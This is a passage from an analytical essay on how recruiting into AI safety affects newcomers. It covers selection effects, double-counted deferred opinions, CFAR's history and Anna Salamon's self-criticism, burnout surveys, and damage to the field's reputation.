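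At a later stage, agreement with the field seems to go with success. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. The application asked them to rank AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth who matched it best and 3.8% of the fifth who matched it worst. That could mean the process favours people who share the field's opinions, or that people who know the subject rank the risks in the expected way and also make better researchers. MATS recommends keeping the question as a quick screen. An applicant with an unusual ranking and a good argument for it would score badly, so MATS could learn something by also asking for the argument.

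### Evidence from a religious movement

The best data on who stays after intense recruiting come from studies of the Unification Church, a new religion founded in Korea. In the 1970s many people believed that it brainwashed its converts. Researchers followed people from their first workshop onwards. The comparison with AI safety is only an analogy, since the church asked for far more and had very different kinds of beliefs.

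In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes tracking more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops around London in 1979. About 90% didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years. She concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Critics of the movement replied that it was remarkable to keep almost 4% of the people who came for one workshop. A recruiting method that fails with nearly everyone can still determine what kind of people make up a small group.

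Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, gave people psychological tests at several points during a 21-day sequence of the church's workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. The 9% who eventually joined were no more convinced than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

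If the same pattern held in AI safety, a long and intense recruiting process would select for people who have few others to talk to, in addition to any selection for agreement. Such people would also be less likely to hear outside objections.

Barker's book on her research compared members with similar people who hadn't joined. A review in The Spectator (1984) noted that she found no strong sign that members were especially suggestible. Members differed most in their answer to a question about their ideals before they met the church: "Something", but they did not know what. That is a fair description of Bob. He may be no more gullible than Alice, only more in need of direction. This would explain how a group could fill up with people like him and still do well on tests of open-mindedness.

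### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for AI safety recruits. Community surveys can't provide one, because someone missing from the next year's survey may have left, skipped it or changed email address, and someone who walked out of the first meeting never took the survey. Published careers don't help much either. IAPS's *Dave Banerjee*, a staff page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a researcher of that name with a Columbia computer science degree who entered the field through several fellowships. The page doesn't mention the EA group. If he is the same person, he came back after leaving, but he had already been through the whole process once, so his case is weak evidence about students who left on the first evening.

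A direct test would be fairly simple. Organisers could give newcomers a short reasoning test when they sign up, assign them at random to an open discussion or to the group's most persuasive session, and contact everyone a year later, including those who never returned. It would also help to ask people who left what they thought, offering them pizza as Hawking suggests. If sceptics made up a fifth of newcomers and stayed at the rates in the invented example, the test would need about a thousand people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for one student group, since even Georgia Tech's received only 359 applications in a year. But Kairos supports over a hundred organisers each semester and could run the test across their groups.

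## What a recruiting aim does to a community's reasoning

If a group's organisers want newcomers to reach a particular conclusion, the group can become much more confident than its evidence warrants. This can happen even if all its members are clever and honest, and every sceptic who came to the first meeting stays.

A recruiting aim can discourage objections, because a member who raises a good one at a welcome evening gets in the way of the evening's purpose. Even if nobody tells her off, the organisers may ask someone else to lead next week's discussion, and she may start saving her doubts for friends. Newcomers then hear fewer doubts than the members have. Organisers also tend to take each new convert as a sign that their arguments are good, although people agree for other reasons too, such as liking the person who is arguing. Members make a similar mistake when they treat ten people's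 agreement as ten pieces of evidence without asking whether the ten got their views from the same source.

### When five opinions are really one

Suppose a newcomer thinks some claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a competent person who investigates the claim is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Each endorsement from such a person should double the newcomer's odds, and each rejection should halve them.

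She meets five members who all endorse the claim. If each of them investigated it separately, her odds should rise to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%. But if none of them investigated it and they all trust the same expert, who did, their five endorsements count as one, and her odds should rise only to 2 to 9, or 18%. If she doesn't know this, she will assign the claim 78% and start endorsing it herself. The next newcomer will hear six endorsements and reach 88%, though nobody has learned anything new about the claim since the expert investigated it.

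Silence can mislead her just as badly. Suppose ten members investigate the claim separately. Six endorse it, and the four who reject it keep quiet.

| What the newcomer hears | What lies behind it | What she concludes | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five endorsements | Five separate investigations | 78% | 78% |
| Five endorsements | One expert whom all five trust | 78% | 18% |
| Six endorsements | Ten investigations, with four doubters keeping quiet | 88% | 31% |

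Deferring to experts is often sensible, since nobody can investigate everything. Some real cases fall between the first two rows, because someone who reads an expert's argument and checks part of it adds some evidence. The double-counting starts when people state a borrowed view as if it were their own. Saying "I'd say 30%, but I'm mostly going by what she thinks" takes a few seconds longer and prevents most of the double-counting. A recruiter has a reason to leave out that qualification, because it makes her less persuasive.

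### A school of reasoning that also recruited

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning techniques, is the best-documented case, mainly because Anna Salamon, its executive director, has criticised it so openly. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, quoting a press report, traces CFAR to 2011, when Salamon worked at MIRI and volunteered to find out how to help people think clearly about AI risk, which they often dismissed. So clear thinking was expected to lead to a particular conclusion before CFAR had a curriculum.

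CFAR was active from 2012 to 2020 (CFAR, 2025). In that time it had about 1,900 attendances at programmes of four and a half days or longer, counting some people more than once. Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way.

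Unlike Salamon, her colleagues Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who joined CFAR in 2012, wanted to build an organisation that took no side on which cause mattered most. In December 2016, after CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety, Salamon admitted in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that she had handled this badly, mostly because of poor planning. Many outsiders thought that CFAR was trying to improve the general public's reasoning. Salamon later said this confusion was no accident, because people gave money and praise when CFAR sounded as if it would do everything.

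CFAR recruited most directly between 2018 and 2020, when it ran workshops called "AI risk for computer scientists", partly to help MIRI find staff. CFAR was open about its interest in recruiting, and in a public question-and-answer session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), it offered to explain why it put so much effort into recruiting and training people for alignment research, and why its staff also wanted to do other work.

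### Learning not to see

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) distinguished puzzles that teach people about the world from puzzles that teach them to stop noticing parts of it. A child whittling a stick is working on a reality-revealing puzzle, because the wood splits if she gets it wrong. Salamon's example of a reality-masking puzzle comes from her work as a maths tutor. Some months into the job, she realised she had been unintentionally learning how to get students to act as if her explanations made sense.

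A recruiter who dislikes hearing doubts can learn to elicit "I'm convinced" in the way a tutor can learn to elicit nods. Tutors find a student's puzzled look unpleasant. A tutor can make it go away by explaining better or by adjusting her tone until the student nods, which is often quicker. She feels relieved either way, so she gets better at producing nods, and the student gets better at nodding. Neither lies, and both would probably say that the lesson had gone well.

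Salamon thought something like this had happened at CFAR. People arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense. They say "I don't know" when they lack respectable evidence, they trust their distaste for certain people and ideas, and they spread their effort over several goals instead of giving everything to one. These habits also make it hard to think about AI risk, which sounds like nonsense to many people at first. A teacher who wants to help people think about it can therefore end up weakening the habits that protect them.

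She didn't think this was always bad, since it sometimes helped people reach true beliefs or change their lives in ways they wanted. But it also made them worse at detecting some kinds of false claims. A student who has learned to ignore his distaste for strange arguments will ignore it for the next one, whether or not that argument is sound.

She had also talked to a few hundred people who were starting to take the most dramatic AI scenarios seriously. Some, she wrote, became confused about when to trust their own judgment, and reasoned that they should pick someone at MIRI or a similar organisation and assume that person knew more about their careers than they did. People who do this supply the extra endorsements in the second row of the table. She guessed that CFAR had done a "strategically significant" amount of masking, though not an "utterly overwhelming" one.

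### Choosing lessons by whom they convince

Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, gave a more specific account, which she labelled "personal guesswork". CFAR's staff couldn't tell whether a class had made the world safer from AI, because finding out would take far too long. They had plenty of evidence on whether it moved people towards AI safety careers, made them think the staff were impressive, or made them likely to defer to MIRI. She believed she was teaching people to think and not persuading them of anything, but this evidence still influenced which techniques she liked and taught.

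Her main example is "internal double crux", a 90-minute exercise in which participants held a conversation with themselves about whether AI risk was real. It was meant to reconcile their abstract beliefs with what they expected to see happen. She had developed it partly from the way mathematicians read a proof and then keep questioning themselves until the result seems obvious. But she gave it a prominent place in workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now thinks it often helped people talk themselves into things they already had some motive to believe. This puzzled one commenter, who remembered the instructors explicitly warning against using the technique that way.

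Counting converts is a bad way to choose an exercise. Suppose one exercise convinces 40 people in 100 if a claim is true and 10 if it is false, while another convinces 60 in either case. An organiser who already believes the claim and counts converts will keep the second. But only the first exercise's converts are evidence for the claim, because the second convinces just as many people if the claim is false. Years later, the organiser may sincerely cite the bright people who changed their minds at her workshops as support for her view.

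MIRI kept some of its research secret, so participants in the workshops for computer scientists couldn't judge it directly. Salamon wanted them to judge MIRI by how well she and her colleagues seemed to think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish, or that went against MIRI's views and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

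She calls this minor and fairly normal deceptiveness, and most people do something similar at job interviews. But it damaged the evidence participants were relying on. Someone who heard several capable people agree with MIRI all weekend could not have known that at least one of them was leaving out her disagreements. By holding back, Salamon also lost the chance to have a clever newcomer explain neural networks to her, or to find out that one of her unfashionable opinions was right.

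### What CFAR changed its mind about

CFAR went quiet in 2020 and piloted its new workshops in November 2025. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, CFAR's main account of the change, Salamon complains chiefly that staff at the old workshops tried to do something "to" their guests without being equally willing to learn from them. She was frightened about AI all the time, and she gave most attention to guests who might do good AI safety work, then to those who might donate, organise alumni or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people whose skills might have broadened her own thinking. Other leaders judged people in similar ways, and she thinks this made the alumni community narrower.

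The post also says that she used to claim, more or less, that CFAR was doing everything in the best or most rational way, so whenever someone publicly suggested an improvement, she felt obliged to adopt it, refute it, or stop such suggestions from coming up again, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She panicked when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she thought many of the staff would lose heart if even a small minority said they were doing it wrong.

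The post mentions recruiting as a reason donors gave, and says that the new CFAR isn't designed to recruit people into AI safety, but it doesn't directly name recruiting as the cause of bad reasoning. It puts more of the blame on fear, on staff who claimed too much authority, and on large sacrifices for distant benefits that nobody could check. In *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote more bluntly that incentives such as moving people into AI safety careers "made my and some others' efforts worse". The two explanations are compatible, since someone who is frightened about AI has a strong motive to recruit, and a recruiter has a motive to sound authoritative.

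The new workshops have the same format as the old ones, with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers over four and a half days. Roughly two thirds of the teaching is old material. The larger changes concern what the staff want and what they ask guests to believe:

- Instructors now work very part-time, so most have other sources of income and purpose. Salamon thinks this makes it easier to ask whether CFAR should change or close.
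- Staff no longer ask guests to adopt a habit because it will somehow help with AI risk. Guests should try it if it makes sense to them, and continue only if they can see it doing some good.
- Salamon wants instructors to avoid signalling that guests should believe them. Some guests have always arrived expecting an expert to tell them what to do, and she wants staff to resist that.

She explains the last point with chess. When you choose your own moves, your losses show you what was wrong with your thinking, but if you play the moves a friend recommends, you may not learn much from losing because the reasoning was your friend's. A community of people who defer would have the same problem, since hardly anyone would know which of their own ideas had failed. She also worries that guests who get used to deferring to CFAR may later defer to somebody much worse.

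Salamon is relieved by the results so far. At the November workshop she felt relaxed around the guests, and they loved a problem-solving exercise similar to ones that had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked. Jack Carroll, another instructor, found it easier to like people when there was nothing to sell them. This is good evidence that the workshop was more pleasant, but weaker evidence that anyone reasoned better afterwards, because Salamon's maths students also seemed happy with her explanations.

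Dropping the recruiting may also make CFAR harder to fund. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and CFAR had enough money for about four months when the post came out. Salamon wrote that she would rather close than return to the old approach. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, strongly opposed the reopening, though a large majority of the people Salamon heard from welcomed it.

### People who say it helped

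Many participants think CFAR improved them. Ben Pace, in a reply to Salamon's 2020 post, described a period at university when he wanted to spend time only with people who cared about existential risk, because everyone else seemed unimportant and dull. But he called such difficulties "transitional" and said the main effect of CFAR's and LessWrong's ideas was to make him much more competent and more honest. Among the replies to *Comment reply*, one participant reported a permanent gain in agency, and another commenter praised CFAR's "heroic effort" to keep good habits of reasoning and thought it had often succeeded.

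Recruiting mattered less to some of the staff. Leah, an instructor for a year in CFAR's early days, knew that some colleagues worked there because they saw it as their best way to reduce the danger from AI. That wasn't her reason, and she says the danger influenced her views on the curriculum and on whom CFAR should recruit much less than it influenced theirs. She thought a workshop had succeeded if people became more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty and could consider conflicting desires with curiosity, instead of arguing themselves into the "right" choice.

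Rose Hadshar's story, also in the replies to Salamon's 2020 post, supports both sides. Her partner had argued with her about effective altruism until she thought she had to either accept conclusions she disliked or admit defeat. It didn't occur to her that she could say she was still unhappy with the argument and wasn't going to change her mind yet. She gave in and took a job she really didn't like. CFAR later indirectly helped her accept that she did want to improve the world, and she returned to that work more willingly.

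These reports deserve some weight, especially on things people can observe about themselves, such as whether they finish more projects. They are weaker evidence of whether someone has become better at spotting false claims, because a person who has just talked himself into a mistake may also feel he is thinking more clearly. Pace made a similar criticism during CFAR's 2019 question-and-answer session. He thought CFAR was producing too little that outsiders could check, and he was worried that one of its co-founders had seemed confused when somebody asked for evidence beyond how much better he felt. A staff member replied that CFAR was trying to help create scientists more than to do science itself, and another said that a good number of AI safety scientists gave it some credit for how they worked.

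### A field that can't easily check itself

Many groups that recruit only enthusiasts still discover their mistakes when their ideas are put into practice. An engineering firm staffed only by people who love its new bridge design will still find out if the bridge falls down. AI safety researchers can test some of their ideas on existing models, but they can't test the belief that matters most to recruiters, that AI may cause a catastrophe, until it is too late for the answer to be useful.

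Two people who replied to *Comment reply* thought this made AI safety an especially bad subject to combine with lessons in reasoning. One pointed out that AI safety offers even less feedback than teaching people to reason. The other said important political topics are good places to apply reasoning skills but poor places to learn them, particularly when the teachers have already made up their minds. Salamon partly disagreed. She said research into what intelligence is sometimes provides feedback, and that it had improved CFAR's classes. She thought the two subjects could go well together if the teachers weren't also seeking influence over their students.

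Newcomers can't rely on an expert consensus about methods either. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with the workshops for computer scientists, asked in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction is misguided. A newcomer will probably choose a direction partly by who seems impressive and whom their friends trust. If recruiters have influenced both, hundreds of people could spend years on one approach because a few respected people favoured it early on. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual world. Those strengths may include reviewers who don't care how many people join the field.

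The community's record on AI progress is a good reason not to exaggerate these effects. In a discussion headed *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic who had once thought it ludicrous to expect AGI by 2047 now thought that the AI safety community had been right about the speed of progress, and had even underestimated it. A community whose reasoning was thoroughly spoiled would be unlikely to do so well against its critics. But people forecasting progress could correct themselves with each new model, which isn't possible for estimates of the chance of extinction. The former sceptic treated the question of risk as a separate debate.

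### What would show the harm

CFAR's history can't show how much of the damage came from recruiting. The account comes mainly from one leader looking back, and she thinks self-help movements with no interest in AI have had much the same problems. One commenter on her 2022 post suggested that Berkeley was partly to blame, because the Bay Area rewards people for spreading ideas and gaining influence.

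Student groups could test for double-counting with little effort. An organiser could privately ask every member to estimate the risk and name the people or arguments that most influenced their estimate. If 50 members give similar estimates and 45 of them name the same two writers, the group has far fewer than 50 independent opinions. To find out whether members lose status by objecting, the organiser could ask a randomly chosen half to give their estimates anonymously and the other half to give theirs in front of the group. If the public answers are closer to the leaders' views, some members are probably hiding their doubts.

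How well a group reasons is harder to measure. Another commenter on the 2022 post had hoped that CFAR would develop "rationality trials", challenges that are hard to game and resemble real problems. The reply was that several people at CFAR had looked into this briefly, found it difficult and moved on. Forecasting would be a reasonable substitute. Members of many groups could predict events that will be settled within a year, such as benchmark results or new laws. Researchers could then compare groups whose funders reward them for career changes with groups whose funders don't. If the rewarded groups forecast just as well, name just as many different sources and give the same answers in public as in private, recruiting targets probably do little harm to reasoning.

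CFAR could also check Salamon's account against its own records. Her account implies that CFAR tended to keep classes that persuaded people, whether or not they improved anyone's reasoning. If the old surveys and planning notes show that staff often dropped persuasive classes because they didn't improve reasoning, her account is probably too harsh.

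## Burnout, distress and people who leave

Pressuring someone into the field achieves very little if he burns out and leaves in the first year. In the worked example, pressuring recruits was no longer better than recruiting them patiently once about 22% of the pressured recruits left early. It is easy to find unhappy people in AI safety, but harder to say why they are unhappy. The work may be stressful, as a lot of ambitious work is. Believing that AI may kill everyone may be distressing whatever job a person does. Or recruiters may have made things worse by rushing people. Only harm from rushing is a reason to avoid pressure in particular, since patiently recruited researchers face the same deadlines and hold the same beliefs. That harm is also the hardest to show, because nobody seems to have compared the health of people recruited in different ways.

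### When an emergency justifies burning out

Some people accept burnout as a consequence of responding to an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) wrote that various people had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She suggested that anyone considering this ask how long the emergency will last and how well they know what would fix it.

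The first question matters because people can always get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals or exercise, or by calling in favours. Skipping sleep makes sense if the next five hours decide everything, but not if the next year does. The second matters because a narrow sacrifice can be worthwhile when someone knows what would solve their problem. In Salamon's example, someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Someone who doesn't know what would help should usually keep their health, friends and odd skills, because these are more likely to turn out useful than whatever they would trade them for.

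Salamon thought AI risk failed mainly on the second question. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or more than thirty years later. But she thought people had poor "maps" of how to make AI safe, and that many who were burning themselves out on one plan might contribute as much, even over a period as short as five years, by building their general abilities. She had seen people exhaust themselves in fairly random machine-learning internships because they thought AI risk demanded it. She had no objection to people pushing their limits on work that excited them.

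Her test can give different results for different people. An engineer who has to finish testing a model before its release next Friday knows what to do and when it will be over, so she can reasonably lose some sleep. A first-year student whom a recruiter urges to drop out usually doesn't know yet what he would work on, so he fails the second question even if he has good reason to expect dangerous AI within three years.

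Buck Shlegeris, replying to Salamon, said he was very unsure but that high levels of burnout might be worth accepting. He thought a reasonable number of people were good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving permanently. This is more plausible if many more people will want to do the work later, because each person's work would then matter more now than in the future.

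His argument depends heavily on what the person would do otherwise. Suppose working 60 hours a week produces one unit of useful work a year, with an even chance of burning out after one year and an even chance of lasting five. The expected total is three units. That is better than doing no useful work, but someone who could do 0.7 units a year elsewhere, at a pace they can keep up, would produce 3.5 over the same five years.

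Salamon agreed that Shlegeris would be right if one engineering project were going to decide everything within a year or two, but she didn't think that was the situation. Someone barely good enough to hire adds only a little more than the next candidate would, and a newcomer can expect to be better at the work in two years. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she still didn't think she was. She also thought the field needed people who notice when a plan has stopped making sense, and expected more of that from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60.

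One commenter asked her to explain how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more good than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. The complaint is fair, because her test gives a reason to keep some general abilities but no way to decide how many hours to spend on them.

Rob Bensinger liked the post but thought that writing of this kind often treats AI and ordinary life as separate. Parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to work on AI risk. He also thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they were less fragile than they believed and were asking too little of themselves. A recruiter who tells a student that he could do more may well be right.

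### What people say they lost

In her earlier post about reality-masking puzzles, Salamon guessed that starting to take dramatic AI scenarios seriously is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. She described people who agonised over buying a hot cocoa because they could spend the money on something important. Others went to the beach with friends, beer and a guitar because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list, and found they couldn't enjoy it any more. Some lost interest in learning maths for its own sake, in their day jobs or in their partners' work.

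A reader of Salamon's 2022 post asked how many people she knew who had lost serious hobbies or interests in this way. She could easily name five who had told her so without prompting, and she suspected it of about twenty more, though this was partly guesswork. Her answer shows that it happens, but gives little idea of how often.

She was also describing herself. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but decided to wait because she expected advanced AI soon and thought she could help make it safe. She consulted people whose judgement she trusted, and a few years later the decision still seemed to have worked out. Eventually she was in "a sort of bleached out depression" and had difficulty caring about anything, and she came to think the decision was partly responsible. She doesn't describe anyone pushing her into it. Her case is evidence that beliefs about AI can lead people to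 give up things they need. This could also happen to someone who learned about the danger from a book.

Kaj Sotala, replying to Salamon's earlier post, said that most of the disruptions on her list had happened to him. He thought they came largely from older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. When a depressed friend clung to him for help, he had the same thoughts about having no right to rest. Demanding moral ideas made this worse. Rejecting the more extreme ones helped, but he recovered more thoroughly once he dealt with the underlying feelings. He suspected that people with such feelings are especially likely to join the rationalist community, because a strict system seems to offer them a way to redeem themselves.

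If Sotala is right, some of the distress in AI safety began before people joined the field, so it would be unfair to blame the field for all of it. But that hardly excuses recruiting by guilt. When a recruiter asks students how they can justify doing anything else, those who already feel worthless will probably agree most quickly, and they are also the ones the recruiter is most likely to harm.

Ben Pace found university difficult but was glad of it overall. For about six months, he began every meet-up by listing ten to fifteen topics and working out which would be the most useful to discuss. Many people found this so tiring that they stopped wanting to see him. Yet he says the same changes led to the strongest friendships of his life and made him much happier overall. The rationality and EA communities had made him anxious about using his time well, but they also eased his fear that his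 career depended on good grades, because he realised that people he knew through them would trust him with work.

Rose Hadshar's partner had argued her into effective altruism and a job she disliked. She got out of that state by reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love*, which gave her a sense that life was too short to be miserable. Later she deliberately tried to take her work more seriously. She knew this was risky and thought that knowing it would protect her, but she made herself very unhappy, stressed and exhausted before going back to working nine to five. She thinks giving up early both times saved her from much worse. Of these four people, only Hadshar clearly describes someone else's arguments pushing her into work she didn't want, and the second time she put the pressure on herself.

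In the most serious case, during CFAR's first year or so, a participant had a manic episode a couple of weeks after attending a workshop. Salamon thought the workshop had plausibly helped to trigger it. Staff learned the warning signs and took precautions that she says mostly worked. She found that meditation retreats, philosophy courses and going away to college also occasionally trigger such episodes, so she doubted that AI or CFAR's ideas were specially to blame. Lost sleep is a well-known trigger for mania, so retreat organizers have good reason to end sessions well before midnight.

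### What the surveys found

The most recent survey comes from the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He discussed it with co-host Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field.

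Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off from work and 59% had some experience of burnout, which could mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. The median respondent reported six different psychological difficulties. About half (52%) said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

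Greenberg didn't say how many people his team had invited when he described the sample, so we can't know whether those who struggled were more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The results he discussed also didn't separate people by how they were recruited.

Bene doubts that the danger from AI explains these numbers. Early-career academics also work long hours and compete for status, and report similar problems. Bene used a chatbot to find comparable figures. They come from several studies with different questions, so the table is only a rough comparison.

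| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% have difficulty | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% have such thoughts frequently |
| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% have clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% report loneliness or isolation | 24% are severely or very severely lonely |
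| Leaving | 45% have considered leaving or cutting back | 51% have considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Bene thinks people in AI safety may prefer to blame the exceptional importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering. A more ordinary explanation is that many of them move from one short-term job to the next. Of 647 people who had completed certain AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. Five months after MATS's extension programme, 17% of one group of 18 were unemployed.

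This explanation doesn't entirely excuse recruiters. If insecure work causes much of the distress, a recruiter can contribute to it by hurrying a student out of a degree to apply for twelve-week fellowships, even without frightening anyone. A student who waits for an offer before leaving avoids some of that insecurity.

Larger surveys of the EA community are more reassuring. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, reports that most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said EA had been neutral or good for their mental health. Answers did not differ significantly between people who focused on the long-term future and those who focused on present problems. If believing in a coming catastrophe caused most of the harm, the first group should have reported worse effects. Newer members and students reported slightly larger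 improvements than others, which would also be surprising if recruiting routinely hurt people.

However, the community health team thinks the survey under-represents people who left after bad experiences. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 84.1% of respondents expected to be involved in EA in three years' time, but it has the same problem. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* have the opposite problem. Their 352 responses come from a survey meant to learn about members who were struggling, so they can't show how common that was.

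A survey of current members can mislead because it misses people who burned out and left. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that recruiters bring in 100 people with pressure and 100 patiently. Forty of the pressured recruits burn out, and 25 of those leave. Twenty-five of the patiently recruited people burn out, and five of those leave. A survey of everyone who remains would find burnout in 15 of the 75 pressured recruits (20%) and 20 of the 95 others (21%), even though the original rates were 40% and 25%. To detect that difference, the survey would also have to include the people who left.

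### Whether recruiting adds to it

Pace explained burnout in a way that implicates recruiters more directly. In the discussion of the 2022 post, he said that the burned-out people he could think of had either worked in poor conditions, with lots of pressure and little power, or acted on an empty promise of support and community. Salamon thought that people sometimes half-deliberately believe such promises because the belief gets them to do more work. She also suspected that others encourage the belief because they want the work done and think it is urgent, though she said this was hard to verify. She hoped the field would spend more time creating a community and less on "causing newcomers to have an expectation of community."

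A recruiter can seem to promise friendship without meaning to. She might invite a lonely student to dinner every week until he joins, then turn to the next newcomer. He may reasonably have thought the dinners meant they were friends. Patient recruiting can do this too, but the drop in attention will be sharper if she was unusually attentive in order to get a quick decision.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a case of burnout at Constellation, a shared workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area for people from many AI safety organisations. The author spent the summer there as a resident. Another resident of the same programme had arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before they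 came.

The author didn't think that workload alone explained this. The resident already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI over lunch, at home and at evening events. This immersion seems to have contributed, but the resident had already more or less decided to join the field, so this isn't a clear case of someone breaking down under a recruiter's pressure. It does suggest that the worked example was too optimistic in assuming that anyone who left early had contributed nothing, since this resident ended up doing less for AI safety than before the programme.

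Guilt might also connect recruiting to later burnout. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg borrowed a distinction between "dirty fuel", such as beating yourself up to get things done, and "clean fuel", such as enthusiasm. He thinks dirty fuel often works but does a lot of psychological harm, and that people are afraid to give it up because it is how they have always managed. One respondent to his survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". A student who joins because a recruiter made him feel guilty may rely on dirty fuel from the start and find it hard to give up. This is plausible, but no one has surveyed recruits to test it.

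Ordinary employers have tested something closer to honest recruiting, the realistic job preview, which tells applicants about the unpleasant parts of a job as well as the attractive ones. Meta-analyses by Phillips (1998), which combined 40 studies, and by Earnest, Allen and Landis (2011) both found that previews reduce turnover only slightly, with correlations below 0.1. If about a quarter of recruits normally leave, a correlation of 0.06 means that roughly five more in every hundred stay. The 2011 analysis also found that previews seemed to work mainly by making the employer look honest.

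Five people in a hundred could matter to a recruiter whose methods gain only about as much as they lose. The comparison supports telling students about rejections, short contracts and the people who burned out. It is much weaker evidence about urgency or repeated contact, because the studies varied what applicants learned, not how hard recruiters pushed them. Most of the jobs were also ordinary ones, such as bank posts, which applicants could accept without having to judge whether humanity might die out.

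Activists resemble AI safety recruits more closely in their motives, but the evidence about them is weaker. Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising (2019), in *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry*, interviewed 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. The activists blamed the emotional weight of knowing how animals suffer, as well as infighting and a movement culture that expected self-sacrifice. Because everyone interviewed had burned out, the study can't show how common burnout is or provide an effect size, and it didn't compare ways of recruiting. Its findings probably apply better to campaign volunteers, such as those in PauseAI, than to salaried researchers.

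One reader of Salamon's 2022 post, drawing on the organiser Jonathan Smucker's book *Hegemony How-To*, said that some activists want to be "hardcore" and dislike being told to work 30 good hours and look after themselves. He thought leaders attract more such people when they appeal to emotion instead of offering money. If so, a recruiter who opens by warning of the end of the world will tend to attract volunteers who are eager to overwork, and a patient first conversation won't be enough to protect them if everyone they meet after joining admires them for overworking.

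## Damage to the field's reputation

An organiser can count the students who join after she pushes them, but not those who stay away because of something a friend told them. In an invented example, a group approaches 200 students in a year and annoys ten, one of whom writes about it in a campus newspaper with 5,000 readers. If 1% of those readers might have joined and the article puts off a fifth of them, the group loses ten more potential members. It has no record of them because nobody from the group spoke to them. A bad story can easily reach far more people than the recruiter did.

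A story about high-intensity recruiting also harms careful groups, since readers may remember only that it was about "AI safety people". Suppose that recruiting this way gains one group a unit of useful work but damages the field's shared reputation, which reduces the work of each of a hundred groups, including that one, by 0.02 units. The group comes out 0.98 units ahead, so an organiser who checks only her own group's results will keep recruiting this way, even though the field as a whole loses one unit.

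### The word "cult"

By 2022 some people inside EA were worried that its student groups looked like cults. In the replies to Hawking's post, a volunteer who mentored organisers advised them to mention their other commitments and not to idolise any one leader. The volunteer feared that parents might ask a university to shut a group down, and had met a would-be organiser who argued with his Mormon parents about EA so persistently that he reminded even a fellow EA of cults. Another reader thought the risk to EA's image was small as long as groups recruited at universities and not in schools. A third said that outsiders might distrust the focus on students because young people are easier to influence.

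These are mostly insiders' guesses about what other people think, so they don't show how many students used the word. Most students probably had no opinion, since even among the most sympathetic students in the New York University survey, few already knew what EA was. A rumour that reaches few people can still do harm if they are friends of someone the group especially wants to recruit, but nobody has shown how often that happened.

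The harshest published criticism is Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, a 2023 essay by a former advocate of longtermism. It quotes an unnamed but prominent member of the San Francisco scene who called that scene a "full grown apocalypse cult". The essay mainly attacks beliefs, not the treatment of students, and argues that people who expect near-infinite value in the future could justify almost anything to protect it. It also quotes leaked minutes from an invitation-only AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, where someone suggested "be Ted Kaczynski", the American who killed people with letter bombs. The essayist concedes that it isn't clear how serious this was. It may well have been a joke to the people in the room, but a much larger audience has now read it as a warning about the whole field.

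### Methods or cause

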